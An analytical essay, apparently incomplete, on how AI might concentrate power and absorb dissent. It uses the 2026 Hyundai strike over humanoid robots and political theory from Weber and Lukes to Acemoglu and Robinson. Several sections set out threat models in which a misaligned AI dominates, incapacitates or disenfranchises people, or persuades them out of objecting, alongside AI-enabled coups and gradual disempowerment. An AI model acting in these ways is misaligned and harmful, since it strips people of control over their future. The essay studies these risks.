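# How AI could concentrate power and absorb or reshape human dissent

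## What would it mean for a technological system to absorb dissent?

Dissent is open or private opposition to those who hold power, whether organised or not. Most of the ways rulers and employers have dealt with it required many people, such as soldiers to clear a square, clerks to keep files, or replacement workers to run a struck factory. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what happens to opposition once machines can do this work. In the scenario they describe, a dominant technological system makes dissent ineffective. The system might be a small group of people with a large AI workforce, an economy that runs mostly without human labour, or an AI system that pursues its own aims. It could crush its opponents, but it might instead buy them off, do without them, or change what they want. Nobody has observed this whole scenario, but political scientists have studied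 several of its parts for decades, and a 2026 labour dispute in South Korea is a small and fairly ordinary place to start.

### A strike about robots

Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, presented a new version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a Las Vegas trade fair in January 2026. Later that month, the Hyundai union declared that "not a single robot" could enter the production floor without a labour-management agreement, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines*. The union's reasoning was mostly about labour costs. One worker earns about 100 million won ($68,000) a year, so staffing a post around the clock takes three workers and costs 300 million won a year, while a robot costs only its upkeep after the purchase. CzechCrunch's *Dělníci vs. stroje* reports that a South Korean state research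 institute puts the price of an Atlas at about $130,000 and expects the robot to pay for itself in roughly two years.

In June, union members voted to authorise a strike, with 92% in favour according to Stan's *Hyundai robot strike* (2026) and 86% according to Rzeczpospolita's *Strajk w fabrykach Hyundaia. Poszło o humanoidy. Związkowcy boją się dwunożnych robotów* (2026). They wanted bigger bonuses, a later retirement age and, by Stan's account, a veto over the robots. Darth Sahara's *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026) relayed a July statement in which Hyundai denied that the robots had anything to do with the strike. The company said that the demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would start work in 2028 at a plant in the United States. Partial stoppages led up to a full-day strike on 21 August,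 the union's first in ten years. By then Hyundai had lost about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to industry estimates in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The two sides settled four days after the full-day strike.

One possibility is that the union opposing the robots loses its leverage, which is whatever opponents can withhold or damage that power-holders need. Here that is labour, and in other cases it is taxes, votes or obedience. Hyundai bargained because it lost roughly 460 cars for every hour a shift stopped. With robots on the line, the members could hold the same rally and the company would lose next to nothing. Strikers' freedom to speak is no guide to their leverage, because nobody needs to silence people whose refusal to work does no damage. A better test is how much a strike costs the employer from one year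 to the next, and by that measure the Hyundai workers still had plenty of leverage in 2026. The company can also reduce their leverage without robots, by building cars elsewhere. CzechCrunch notes that its plant in Georgia has no union, and Lee reports that the plant's yearly capacity is planned to grow from 300,000 to 500,000 vehicles by 2028.

Repression means preventing or punishing opposition by force, threat or surveillance. Hyundai's treatment of its union slightly resembled this. As part of the settlement, the company withdrew the damages claims and provisional seizures it had filed against the union, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*. People will disagree about whether such claims count as repression, because they are an ordinary legal remedy but also threaten the finances of anyone who thinks of striking. A better sign of repression is a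 gap between what people say in public and in private. Political scientists call it preference falsification when people profess views they do not hold, usually from fear. Under repression, an anonymous survey would still find the opposition, and people would express it openly again once the threat went away.

The settlement looks more like co-optation, which means neutralising opponents by giving them places, benefits or recognition in exchange for dropping their challenge. Each member received a raise, a large bonus and 15 company shares, which the union values together at 40.84 million won per head for the year. The shares give members a small stake in a company whose share price more than doubled after Atlas's debut, then fell almost to where it started, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor steps up physical AI push amid Chinese competition, stock slump* (2026). The union got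 much less on the robots, an agreement that the two sides would discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Generous terms on everything except the challenge itself are a sign of co-optation.

But a fair bargain can look much like co-optation. In 1960 the dockers' union on the American West Coast signed an agreement lifting its restrictions on labour-saving devices (ILWU Local 19, *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)*, 1960). Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* describes the benefits members got in return, which were meant to protect them against the machines' effect on their work and job security. These benefits addressed the dockers' grievance, and the dockers could still reopen the question. In 1971 and 1972 they closed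 the Pacific ports for 134 days in a dispute centred on the mechanisation of freight. The Hyundai union also did not give up any right to strike over robots later, so "co-optation" at best partly describes what happened there.

Finally, members might drop their opposition because of preference shaping, which means changing what people believe or want so that they no longer object. Hyundai said after the deal that "both parties" recognised AI and robotics as an essential part of the future, but this was the company's account of the union's view, and a vote for a pay rise is little evidence of what anyone thinks of Atlas. To show that preference shaping had occurred, we would need to know the members' private opinions before and after, and what changed them.

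How people come to change their minds matters because they also do so for good reasons. Suppose Hyundai had shown its workers the figures on cheap Chinese competitors, the union's own economists had checked them, and the members had concluded that a carmaker without robots would go out of business. That would be honest persuasion, because Hyundai could state its methods openly, the workers had other sources, and they would presumably keep their new view after learning how they had reached it. If any of these conditions fails, suspicion is reasonable, though a sincere argument can also fail one if its audience is badly informed.

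Losing a fair vote is different again, because the losers still want what they wanted before. When the Hyundai members voted on the settlement, 61.5% of voters approved it on a turnout of 78.6%, or slightly less than half of the whole membership. Those who voted no kept their jobs and their opinions, and could vote again in the next round. Such a defeat is fair as long as the losers can speak freely, have some say in what goes on the ballot and have a real chance of winning another time. The Hyundai members had to vote on the agreement as a whole, so they could not accept the bonus while rejecting the robots.

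### Power without a visible conflict

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", in the translation that Stead and Hobbs quote in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees. The definition applies whether the power comes from money, office, soldiers or machines. It works well for a strike, where the conflict is open and observers can see which side gives way.

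It is harder to apply where nobody pushes for change. The political theorist Steven Lukes addressed this problem in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), which distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first is winning open conflicts, as when a union strikes and the outcome shows whether it or the company had more power. The second is keeping issues off the agenda, so that a grievance exists but never reaches the point of decision. The third, which Lukes added, is shaping what people want, so that they accept an arrangement that harms them and no conflict arises. The Hyundai settlement partly resembles the second, since the robots moved from the list of demands to a list of topics for discussion. The published terms do not show whether the company arranged this or the union simply cared more about the bonus.

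To show how power that leaves no conflict behind might be detected, Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed rules against smoke in 1949. Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, was dominant, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep people from raising the issue, without the company doing much. The comparison with East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary's citizens might have demanded under another employer.

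The usual objection to Lukes is that he lets the analyst decide what other people "really" want, so anyone who disagrees with the analyst counts as a victim of manipulation. This serious objection applies just as strongly to claims about AI and contented populations. Lukes's answer was to look at how people behave when power over them weakens. On the standard account, low-caste Hindus in India accepted their place, but he pointed out that many converted to other religions when they had the chance. Such behavior provides some evidence, but it can be observed only if power does weaken.

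*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition captures the same difference without appealing to real interests. Lost leverage and repression leave people with their goals but take away the means of achieving them, whereas preference shaping interferes with the setting of goals. Someone whose preferences have been shaped may well achieve everything they aim for.

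### Three kinds of dominant system

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from someone, then plans and carries out the steps with little human direction, for instance by running software, writing code or sending messages. Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what people intend. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), as Chin and colleagues summarise it, treats alignment, rather than intelligence itself, as the central challenge of advanced AI. It matters here whose intentions count, because an AI agent that faithfully serves a dictator is well aligned with the dictator.

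In late 2026, AI is further along in persuasion than in factory work. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI systems beat debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The factory tasks humanoid robots are learning are narrow. Boston Dynamics' Atlas was practising how to pick up wheels and carry parts between workbenches at a training centre in Georgia, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *From robot stunts to real work* describes. Xiaomi's founder claims a 98% success rate for humanoids at one nut-fitting station in the company's car factory, up from 90% when they started on the line in March, according to Rzeczpospolita. Hyundai plans to be able to build 30,000 Atlas units a year by 2028 and to start them on sorting and moving parts. But Boston Dynamics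 lost 626.6 billion won in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026), and Hyundai expects humanoids in its future factories only from 2032.

The simplest kind of dominant system consists of people who command AI. Writers on the subject usually expect it to bring repression and to reduce the leverage of soldiers, police and senior officials, who seldom think of themselves as having any. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always relied on a ruling coalition whose members could turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace that coalition. The extreme version is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI systems in place of human supporters. Such a group would also have the means to co-opt dissent on a large scale. The computing capacity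 it would need is already concentrated in a few companies. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

An automated economy, in which AI systems do most of the labour, management and investment, might have nobody in command. Writers most often associate it with people losing leverage. This process is usually called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any planned takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, argue that incentives could pull each of these domains away from what people want. Because culture is one of them, what people want might also change without anyone intending it. Hyundai falls between this case and the previous one. Its managers choose to buy robots and could choose otherwise,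 but they are under pressure from cheaper Chinese rivals. If that pressure were strong enough, it would hardly matter who the managers were.

An AI system with aims of its own would be a failure of alignment. Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways such a system could disempower people: domination, where it actively exercises power over them; incapacitation, where it undermines their power to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, where it plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. Domination corresponds roughly to repression, and incapacitation to lost leverage. Disenfranchisement has no exact counterpart among the fates of the Hyundai union, because people might suffer it without ever having opposed anything. Many writers add preference shaping to the list, arguing that a system good at persuasion could use it more easily than force. Co-optation comes up less often, perhaps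 because it assumes that the system still needs something from the people it co-opts.

### Extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs define the worst outcome, extreme AI-driven power concentration, as a scenario that meets three conditions. AI helps one actor or a small group acquire enough economic, political, military or ideological power "to severely disempower a majority of people", they use that power to do so, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

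This definition excludes, for example, a rich technology company that voters can still regulate and a dictator whose hold on power will probably end when he dies. Stead and Hobbs do not define "severely" or specify which majority counts. They speak elsewhere of global disempowerment, but a seizure of power in one mid-sized country would disempower nearly everyone there and only a small fraction of humanity. The definition also requires an actor whom AI enables, so an automated economy that nobody steers seems to fall outside it. An AI system acting for itself fits awkwardly, because it would be both the tool and the user. Yet Stead and Hobbs count human redundancy, the loss of the value of people's labour and cooperation, among the mechanisms of entrenchment, and an unsteered economy would cause that loss.

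Stead and Hobbs's definition requires an actor to exercise its power to disempower others, so it excludes a ruler who could override everyone but chooses not to. Lukes, in the second edition of his book (2005), insisted that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use. A plainer definition that follows Lukes and stays close to Weber is that extreme power concentration is a state in which one actor or a small group can get its way on most matters despite the resistance of everyone else. This definition applies whether or not the ruler uses that power, and it does not require the state to last. Whether it would last is a separate question of lock-in, which means that opponents can no longer change a state of affairs for a very long time.

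Neither formula settles how to interpret a population that has stopped objecting. People may be unable to contest the order they live under, or most of them may, on reflection, like it. Somebody would have to try opposing the order to find out which explanation is right.

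## Why did earlier critics say that technology and markets absorb opposition?

In the 1950s and 1960s, social critics in France and the United States asked why so few people in rich countries seemed to want a different society. Wages were rising, and anyone could buy a revolutionary book without police interference. The critics concluded that a modern society could neutralise its opponents without defeating them. They disagreed about how this happened, and most of them relied on striking examples rather than the data a political scientist would want.

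### Useless revolt and the magnificent bribe

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964), argued that anyone who wants to act has to use "technique", and that using it changes what they can do. By technique he meant any method people adopt for its efficiency, including machinery, advertising and party discipline. Someone who writes a revolutionary book needs a publisher, who needs buyers and will not print anything that attacks the buyers' deepest taboos. People who want to change politics need a large party, which in turn needs money and obedience. Even campers who go to the woods to escape everyday life arrive in such numbers that the authorities introduce licences and compulsory sites.

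Ellul thought that the rebellion which survives this process helps to keep the peace. He wrote that the finished technical society grants everyone "the bonus of useless revolt and of an acquiescent smile". He imagines a man frustrated with his work, his housing and his sex life who reads a novel by Henry Miller. The novel expresses his anger so powerfully that he feels he has already rebelled. Readers of *Krokodil*, the official Soviet satirical magazine, got similar relief and stopped criticising, at least until the next issue. Ellul believed that surrealism, pacifism and communism all worked this way without their members knowing it.

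The limited evidence on whether expressing anger reduces it goes against Ellul. The psychologist Brad Bushman (2002) had angry students hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had provoked them. Afterwards they were angrier and more aggressive than students who had sat quietly. Anger at an employer may work differently from anger at a stranger in a laboratory. Ellul's main historical example doesn't support him either. He claimed that jazz reconciled enslaved Black Americans to their slavery, but jazz developed around 1900, decades after abolition, and it did not keep Black Americans from winning the Civil Rights Act in 1964.

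Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul defined technique too broadly, according to The New Atlantis (2015). He had a point, because if technique includes both a factory and a pacifist pamphlet, it is hard to think of any opposition that would fall outside it. Ellul also expected people to become more and more alike, but Ted Lewis's prelude to Ellul and Lewis's *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques," The Technological Society* (2024) cites Peter Fallon's nearly opposite view that recent propaganda works by keeping people divided and confused.

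The American critic Lewis Mumford argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that industrial society offers everyone food, housing, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly get before. In return, people must ask for nothing that the system does not provide and must take everything it does provide, in the amounts it requires. Mumford called this exchange "a magnificent bribe" and admitted that the goods were real. But someone who depends on the system for everything can no longer turn down part of the offer. In the title of *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, Zachary Loeb calls the modern arrangement blackmail.

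Mumford's view of automation also matters for AI, because he thought it had removed a weakness of earlier systems of power, their dependence on people who might disobey. The kings of the early Near East built pyramids with what he called human machines, armies of workers and soldiers under a single command. These broke down whenever a link in the chain of command failed, and they consisted of people with purposes of their own. But Mumford did not address why anyone would keep offering the bribe if machines have replaced the people who might disobey. His arguments about the bribe and automation are consistent only while the system still needs people for something, if only as customers.

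He presented this as "a warning against what may happen" and thought that people could still cut the system back. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that Mumford convinces readers who already feel that society is in crisis, and that the strength of his argument contributes little. This seems right about the essay, which asserts that the bribe exists but does not try to show that anyone gave up a demand because of it.

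The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), thought that people in affluent societies no longer knew what they had given up in exchange for comfort. When a society keeps raising living standards, refusing to go along with it looks "socially useless" and also harms the person who refuses. Over time people come to want the things the economy is organised to sell. Marcuse called such wants false needs if particular social interests impose them on people and they perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery or injustice, however good it feels to satisfy them. A worker who watches the same television programmes as his boss, for example, has less reason to think about the inequality that remains between them.

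Marcuse asked who should decide which needs are false. He answered that individuals must decide for themselves, but only once they are free to do so, and that no tribunal may decide for them. This leaves nobody who can decide now. Lukes faced the same problem with real interests but, unlike Marcuse, proposed a way to test such claims.

Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong* (2021) reads Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* as an explanation of capitalism's unexpected resilience. Its prediction did badly at first. In May 1968, after two decades of rising wages, millions of French workers joined one of the largest general strikes in history. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that Western Europeans who had grown up in prosperity cared more than their elders about self-expression and having a say. Comfort seems to have given some people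 new reasons to object. But Marcuse had also written that some forces could break up the society, although the dominant tendency was to contain them.

### Turning opposition into business

The Situationists, a small group of European artists and revolutionaries founded in 1957, argued that power absorbs rebellious ideas once they circulate. The Situationist International's *All The King's Men* (1963) claims that power "creates nothing; it coopts", in the English version on the Bureau of Public Secrets site. The Situationists' own word was recuperation. Unlike co-optation, recuperation does not require opponents to accept anything, because other people take their words and images and use them to support what the opponents attacked. The Situationists expected this to happen to their own work, and it did. In 2009 the French government declared the papers of Guy Debord, their leading theorist,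 a national treasure to keep Yale University from buying them.

The philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari gave a more general account in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They argued that earlier societies were held together by shared codes that told people what things meant. Capitalism needs only rules, which they called axioms, for connecting flows of money, labour and goods, and it can always add another. When unions become too strong to ignore, employers and the state add a rule for collective bargaining, and wages then rise alongside profits, without anyone having to persuade the unionists that capitalism is good. In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), they added that governments also take rules away, as Chile's did after the 1973 coup.

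The British philosopher Nick Land borrowed heavily from them in the 1990s and largely left out the accommodation. *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Linartas Tuomas, 2022) reports that Land said in an interview that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process. The reasoning is roughly that firms invest profits in machines and calculation, which bring in more profit to invest. No one plans this process, yet it gets around obstacles as if it had a goal. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land called the history of capitalism an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources. The enemy is humanity, and laws and customs that slow the process belong to what he called the Human Security System. In this account, capitalism does not need to bribe workers. *On Nick Land* (McKenzie Wark, 2017) quotes a passage in which industrial machines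 break up the working class itself.

Land welcomed this prospect and later turned to the authoritarian far right. Tuomas objects that Land read Deleuze and Guattari selectively, taking up what they wrote about capitalism breaking through limits and dismissing their later warnings about the dangers. Oscar Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, grants that Land captured how it feels when technical systems change faster than people can deliberate. But Tyler argues that Land treats a tendency as an agent and leaves out labour, law and class conflict. This is the main problem with calling capital an AI, because a feedback loop can explain why investment in machines grows without there being a single mind that wants it to grow. The blogger Scott Alexander later described an automated economy that he said was inspired by Land.

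### The demand for autonomy at work

Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello collected much better evidence in *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999). They observed that pay alone does not make people, particularly managers, commit themselves to a firm. Managers also want reasons to believe that their work is worthwhile and fair, and the pursuit of profit does not supply them. Firms therefore borrow these reasons, sometimes from their own critics. To see which reasons firms were using, Boltanski and Chiapello compared about sixty French management texts from 1959 to 1969 with a similar number from 1989 to 1994.

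The critics of 1968 had made two kinds of complaint. Boltanski and Chiapello call complaints about poverty, inequality and exploitation the social critique, and complaints about oppression, dull work and a life without creativity or authenticity the artistic critique. The demand for autonomy belonged mostly to the artistic critique, but it was also about power. On 16 May 1968 the CFDT, one of France's main union federations, called for replacing "industrial and administrative monarchy" with self-management, in which the workforce would run the firm together. Workers at the Lip watch factory in Besançon tried something like it in 1973, when they occupied the plant to stop layoffs, made and sold watches themselves and paid their own wages. Police cleared the factory that August.

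Employers and the government first responded by raising pay. The Grenelle negotiations at the end of May 1968 raised the minimum wage by 35% and other wages by about 10%. But strikes, absenteeism and high staff turnover continued into the early 1970s, and large pay rises became harder to afford after the 1973 oil crisis. More employers then tried giving people some control over their work, for example through flexible hours, more varied jobs and teams that organised their own tasks. This could also save money, because employers needed fewer supervisors when workers managed themselves.

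The management texts show how far the change went, at least on paper. Writers in the 1960s wanted to limit the power of domineering bosses by setting managers objectives and judging them on results, and they assumed that good managers would have secure careers. Writers in the 1990s attacked hierarchy itself. They described the firm as a network of temporary projects and the boss as a coach, and they praised spontaneity, creativity and openness to others. Boltanski and Chiapello trace these qualities directly to the vocabulary of May 1968.

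An employee in the 1990s could often decide how to carry out a project, but firms had not adopted self-management, and employees had hardly more say than in the 1960s over whether the company would close the site. Secure careers also went out of favour, and the 1990s authors offered "employability" instead, meaning skills and contacts that help someone find the next project. French union membership roughly halved between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, so workers had less leverage to demand anything else.

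Many people really did prefer the new jobs, so it would be wrong to call this a trick. But it was hardly an agreement either. The Hyundai workers could read their settlement and vote on it, while nobody asked French workers whether they would give up security for autonomy. Often managers and skilled staff got more freedom while temporary and subcontracted workers got the insecurity.

The study's main weakness is that it draws on management texts, whose advice firms may ignore. Boltanski and Chiapello therefore also used labour statistics and surveys, in which French employees reported more discretion but also more time pressure. It is harder to show that the critics had much to do with the change. Toyota had developed its team-based production methods in Japan well before 1968, and Western carmakers copied those methods because they were losing to Toyota. Competition and recession might have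 made French firms more flexible even without the student protests of 1968. One reply is that competition does not explain why firms justified the change in the language of those protests. Boltanski and Chiapello point to former radicals who became consultants and managers in the 1980s and brought their ideas with them. This evidence is more persuasive about the language than about the reorganisation.

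### Does the benefit explain the absorption?

The political theorist Jon Elster objected to the style of explanation that several of these arguments use. Showing that harmless revolt keeps a society stable does not show that it exists for that reason. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster set out what a valid explanation of this kind would need. A practice must have an effect that benefits some group. The people who produce the effect must not intend it, and the group that benefits must not recognise it. The effect must also keep the practice going through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group. Elster complained that social scientists usually show the benefit without showing that this loop exists.

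Ellul, for example, insists that nobody planned the soothing effect of rebellious novels, but he never says how that effect would cause more of them to appear. He explains why publishers print books that sell, but they would do this whether or not the books calmed anyone. His explanation of *Krokodil* is stronger because he says the Soviet state permitted criticism in the belief that repressing it would be worse. This is an ordinary explanation based on intentions, and historians could check it in the archives.

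The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that we can have good reason to believe something exists because of its benefits before we know the mechanism. Naturalists, for example, recognised that animals were adapted to their surroundings before Darwin explained how. He was right, but the naturalists had an enormous number of cases. To defend a functional explanation of absorption, one would need to show that capitalist societies regularly absorb opposition when doing so would help them but not otherwise, and none of these critics made that comparison.

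A better reply to Elster is to describe the mechanism. Employers who lose money to strikes look for ways to end them, consultants sell whatever seemed to work elsewhere, and competitors copy it or lose staff. At each step people act for their own reasons, and no one has to care about the survival of capitalism. The study of French management comes close to describing such a mechanism. Political scientists who study co-optation usually assume a simpler one, in which a ruler knowingly buys off particular rivals.

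Another worry is that no evidence could count against the theory. Ellul writes that people may publish any doctrine until it seems to have a real subversive effect, at which point the channels of communication exclude it. By this reasoning, a radical book that is on sale must be harmless, and one that is not must have been suppressed. Deleuze and Guattari can likewise treat every successful reform as one more axiom. Elster noticed a related habit among Marxists, who could explain almost any policy by switching between the short-term and long-term interests of capital.

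The theory is worth testing only if it predicts in advance which demands will be granted. The French case suggests a version that does this. It predicts that employers will grant the parts of a demand that are compatible with their control over the firm and resist the parts that would transfer that control, and that their opponents will have less leverage afterwards. The demand for autonomy at work fits this prediction fairly well. But the case is weak support for the theory, because it helped to inspire the theory and the prediction was made after the events.

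### Was the rebellion a threat?

The Canadian philosophers Joseph Heath and Andrew Potter argue in *The Rebel Sell* (2004) that the counterculture offered little opposition for markets to absorb. Their opening example is *Adbusters*, an anti-consumerist magazine that began selling its own brand of running shoe. Heath and Potter think the magazine's ideas had never been at odds with consumer capitalism, so selling shoes did not betray them. They argue that people mostly buy things to distinguish themselves from others. On this view, countercultural rebels have always been among the consumer economy's best customers, because someone who rejects mass taste needs a constant supply of less common goods.

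Heath and Potter separate dissent from deviance. A dissenter objects to a particular rule and would accept a better one, while a deviant breaks rules for his own benefit or simply because they are rules. They think the counterculture confused the two and neglected dull reforms that would have worked, such as ending the tax deduction for advertising. Ellul would have agreed with part of this. He too wrote that Miller's eroticism and André Breton's surrealism threatened nobody, but he believed they diverted energy that would otherwise have been dangerous. Heath and Potter see no reason to think this energy existed, and Ellul offers little evidence for it.

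Their argument works best for music, fashion and lifestyle. It works less well for the workplace, where the artistic critique was accompanied by occupations and millions of lost working days. Self-management was a real threat to employers when the Lip workers were selling the company's watches themselves. Hindsight may also distort the argument, since a movement nearly always looks harmless once it has been absorbed.

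### Opposition that changed the system

The eight-hour day is evidence against the view that capitalism turns every demand to its advantage. American unions called a national strike for it on 1 May 1886, and employers in many countries fought it for decades. Some gave way for business reasons, as Henry Ford did in 1914, when he cut shifts from nine hours to eight and introduced the five-dollar day after a year in which his workforce had turned over several times. France passed an eight-hour law in 1919, when strikes and the Russian Revolution had frightened many governments into concessions. The first convention of the International Labour Organization set the same limit for industry that year.

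Most of the people who marched for the eight-hour day wanted a shorter working day, and they got it. The reform did leave private ownership in place and make workers less inclined to revolt, but critics who therefore call it a defeat are judging the marchers by a goal that only some of them had. The workers also kept their unions and their ability to strike, and had more free time to organise. The French workers of the 1990s, by contrast, had received part of what an earlier generation demanded but had weaker unions with which to pursue the rest.

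Women's suffrage is an even clearer case, because the new voters affected what governments did. The economist Grant Miller (2008) compared American states that enfranchised women at different times and found that public health spending rose soon afterwards and child mortality fell by 8 to 15%. One could describe this as absorption, since the state and the political parties survived and politicians quickly learned to court women. But politicians had to court them because women could now vote them out, and women kept that power after winning any one policy.

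## Why do rulers and owners need ordinary people, and what would AI change?

Many writers on AI think that the powerful treat ordinary people tolerably well mainly because they need things from them, as American politicians came to need women's votes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers and owners need labour, taxes, soldiers and officials to keep and use their power.
2. Ordinary people supply most of these things and can withhold them.
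3. The threat of withholding them gives people leverage, which is a large part of why rulers grant rights and share wealth.
4. AI systems and robots could supply the same things and would not withhold them.
5. People would then lose this leverage, and rulers and owners would have less reason to grant rights or share wealth.

This dependence argument is about incentives, so it does not show that rulers would behave badly. A government that no longer needed its citizens might still look after them out of conviction or habit. But the citizens would depend on its goodwill, and could do little if the next government had less goodwill.

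### Borrowed eyes and hands

The argument that rulers need ordinary people is much older than AI. Around 1550 a French law student, Étienne de La Boétie, asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how one man could dominate a whole country. He reasoned that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. If they stopped obeying, he would fall without a fight. La Boétie thought they usually keep obeying because too many of them profit from the tyranny. In his account, five or six men share the tyrant's spoils, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred. A ruler therefore needs some of his subjects much more than others.

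David Hume similarly wrote in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that governors have "nothing to support them but opinion", because the governed are always stronger. He accepted that a Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals. But the emperor still had to persuade his guards, which he would not need to do if they were machines.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into practical advice. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) lists 198 ways to withhold cooperation, including strikes, boycotts and refusing to pay taxes. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, pointed out in 1989 that refusal achieves little when a ruler does not need the people who refuse, for instance because he wants to drive them out. They then have to win over people he does need. If AI replaced nearly everyone, the ruler might not need anyone they could win over.

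In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the historian Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and men for their wars and had to bargain with the people who had them, and that this bargaining could lead to lasting rights. Charles I of England, for example, governed without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots left him short of money in 1640. A Parliament he summoned that year made him accept a law requiring Parliament to meet at least every three years. But Tilly thought rulers could also raise the means for war without bargaining. Russia's rulers built a large army mostly by coercing peasants through their landlords.

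### Taxes, soldiers and laws

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to modern states. It argues that elections are the most visible reason governments respond to their citizens, but that the everyday need for people's cooperation may matter more. Most governments depend largely on taxes from their citizens, so they benefit when people are healthy, educated and productive. If AI systems did most of the work, more tax revenue would come from the profits they generate, and governments would have less financial reason to pay for schools.

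The need for soldiers and police restrains governments in two ways. If a government badly mistreats the part of the population it recruits them from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues add that people write, interpret and enforce the law using their own judgement. If AI systems took over this work, the law might become too complicated for citizens to use against the state. This is the least convincing of the three points, because AI could equally explain the law to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

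This could happen without anyone planning it. Ministries would adopt AI because it is cheaper and rival states are adopting it. Citizens might well be pleased with lower crime and better services. They would still vote, but the politicians they elected might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them.

One remedy would be to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the government for income but no longer have economic leverage over it.

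A state would probably not stop needing taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once. It might collect most of its revenue from AI companies and still rely on human police for decades. The police would keep their leverage, but they might use it to get higher pay for themselves. The tyrant La Boétie described stayed in power by sharing his spoils with a few thousand useful people, and a partly automated state could do the same with fewer people.

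### When would a ruler give way?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), model a ruling elite that faces the threat of revolution and can make concessions or use repression. A much simplified version shows what AI might change. Suppose a ruler earns 100 a year and his opponents demand a concession that would cost him *c*. He could repress them at a cost of *R*, and for simplicity this always works. Or he could ignore them, in which case their strikes cost him *S* and there is a probability *p* of a revolution that costs him *L*. Ignoring them therefore costs *S* + *pL* on average. A purely selfish ruler picks whichever option costs least. The numbers here are invented:

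| Situation | Concede (*c*) | Repress (*R*) | Ignore (*S* + *pL*) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers and police | 25 | 40 | 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50 | Concede |
| Cheaper repression | 25 | 15 | 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50 | Repress |
| Less harmful strikes | 25 | 40 | 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 | Ignore |

The ruler gives way at first because both alternatives are worse. If AI makes surveillance and policing cheaper, he switches to repression. If AI does the strikers' jobs, he needs neither concessions nor police. The probability of revolution also falls in this case, assuming revolutions are harder to win without effective strikes. The most he would concede is the smaller of *R* and *S* + *pL*, which is 40 in the first row, 15 in the second and 7 in the third. His opponents can still bargain in the third row, but only for concessions that leave him less than 7 worse off.

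Acemoglu and Robinson mainly ask why elites grant the vote when they could hand out money instead. Their answer is that a ruler can stop paying once the crowds go home. His opponents know this, so they hold out for something that will still protect them when they are weaker. There is some evidence that this happened in Britain. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the farm labourers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, the year before the Great Reform Act extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson also allow the elite to take the vote back by a coup if they would lose little by doing so, so the vote may not last if the elite regains its strength.

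The model leaves out any goodwill the ruler might have, an omission that matters more as he gets richer. If AI raised his income from 100 to 10,000, a concession of 25 would cost him 0.25% of his income instead of 25%, and even a slightly generous ruler might pay it without any threat. He would be much less likely to give up control, because a higher income does not make that a smaller sacrifice in the same way.

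### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

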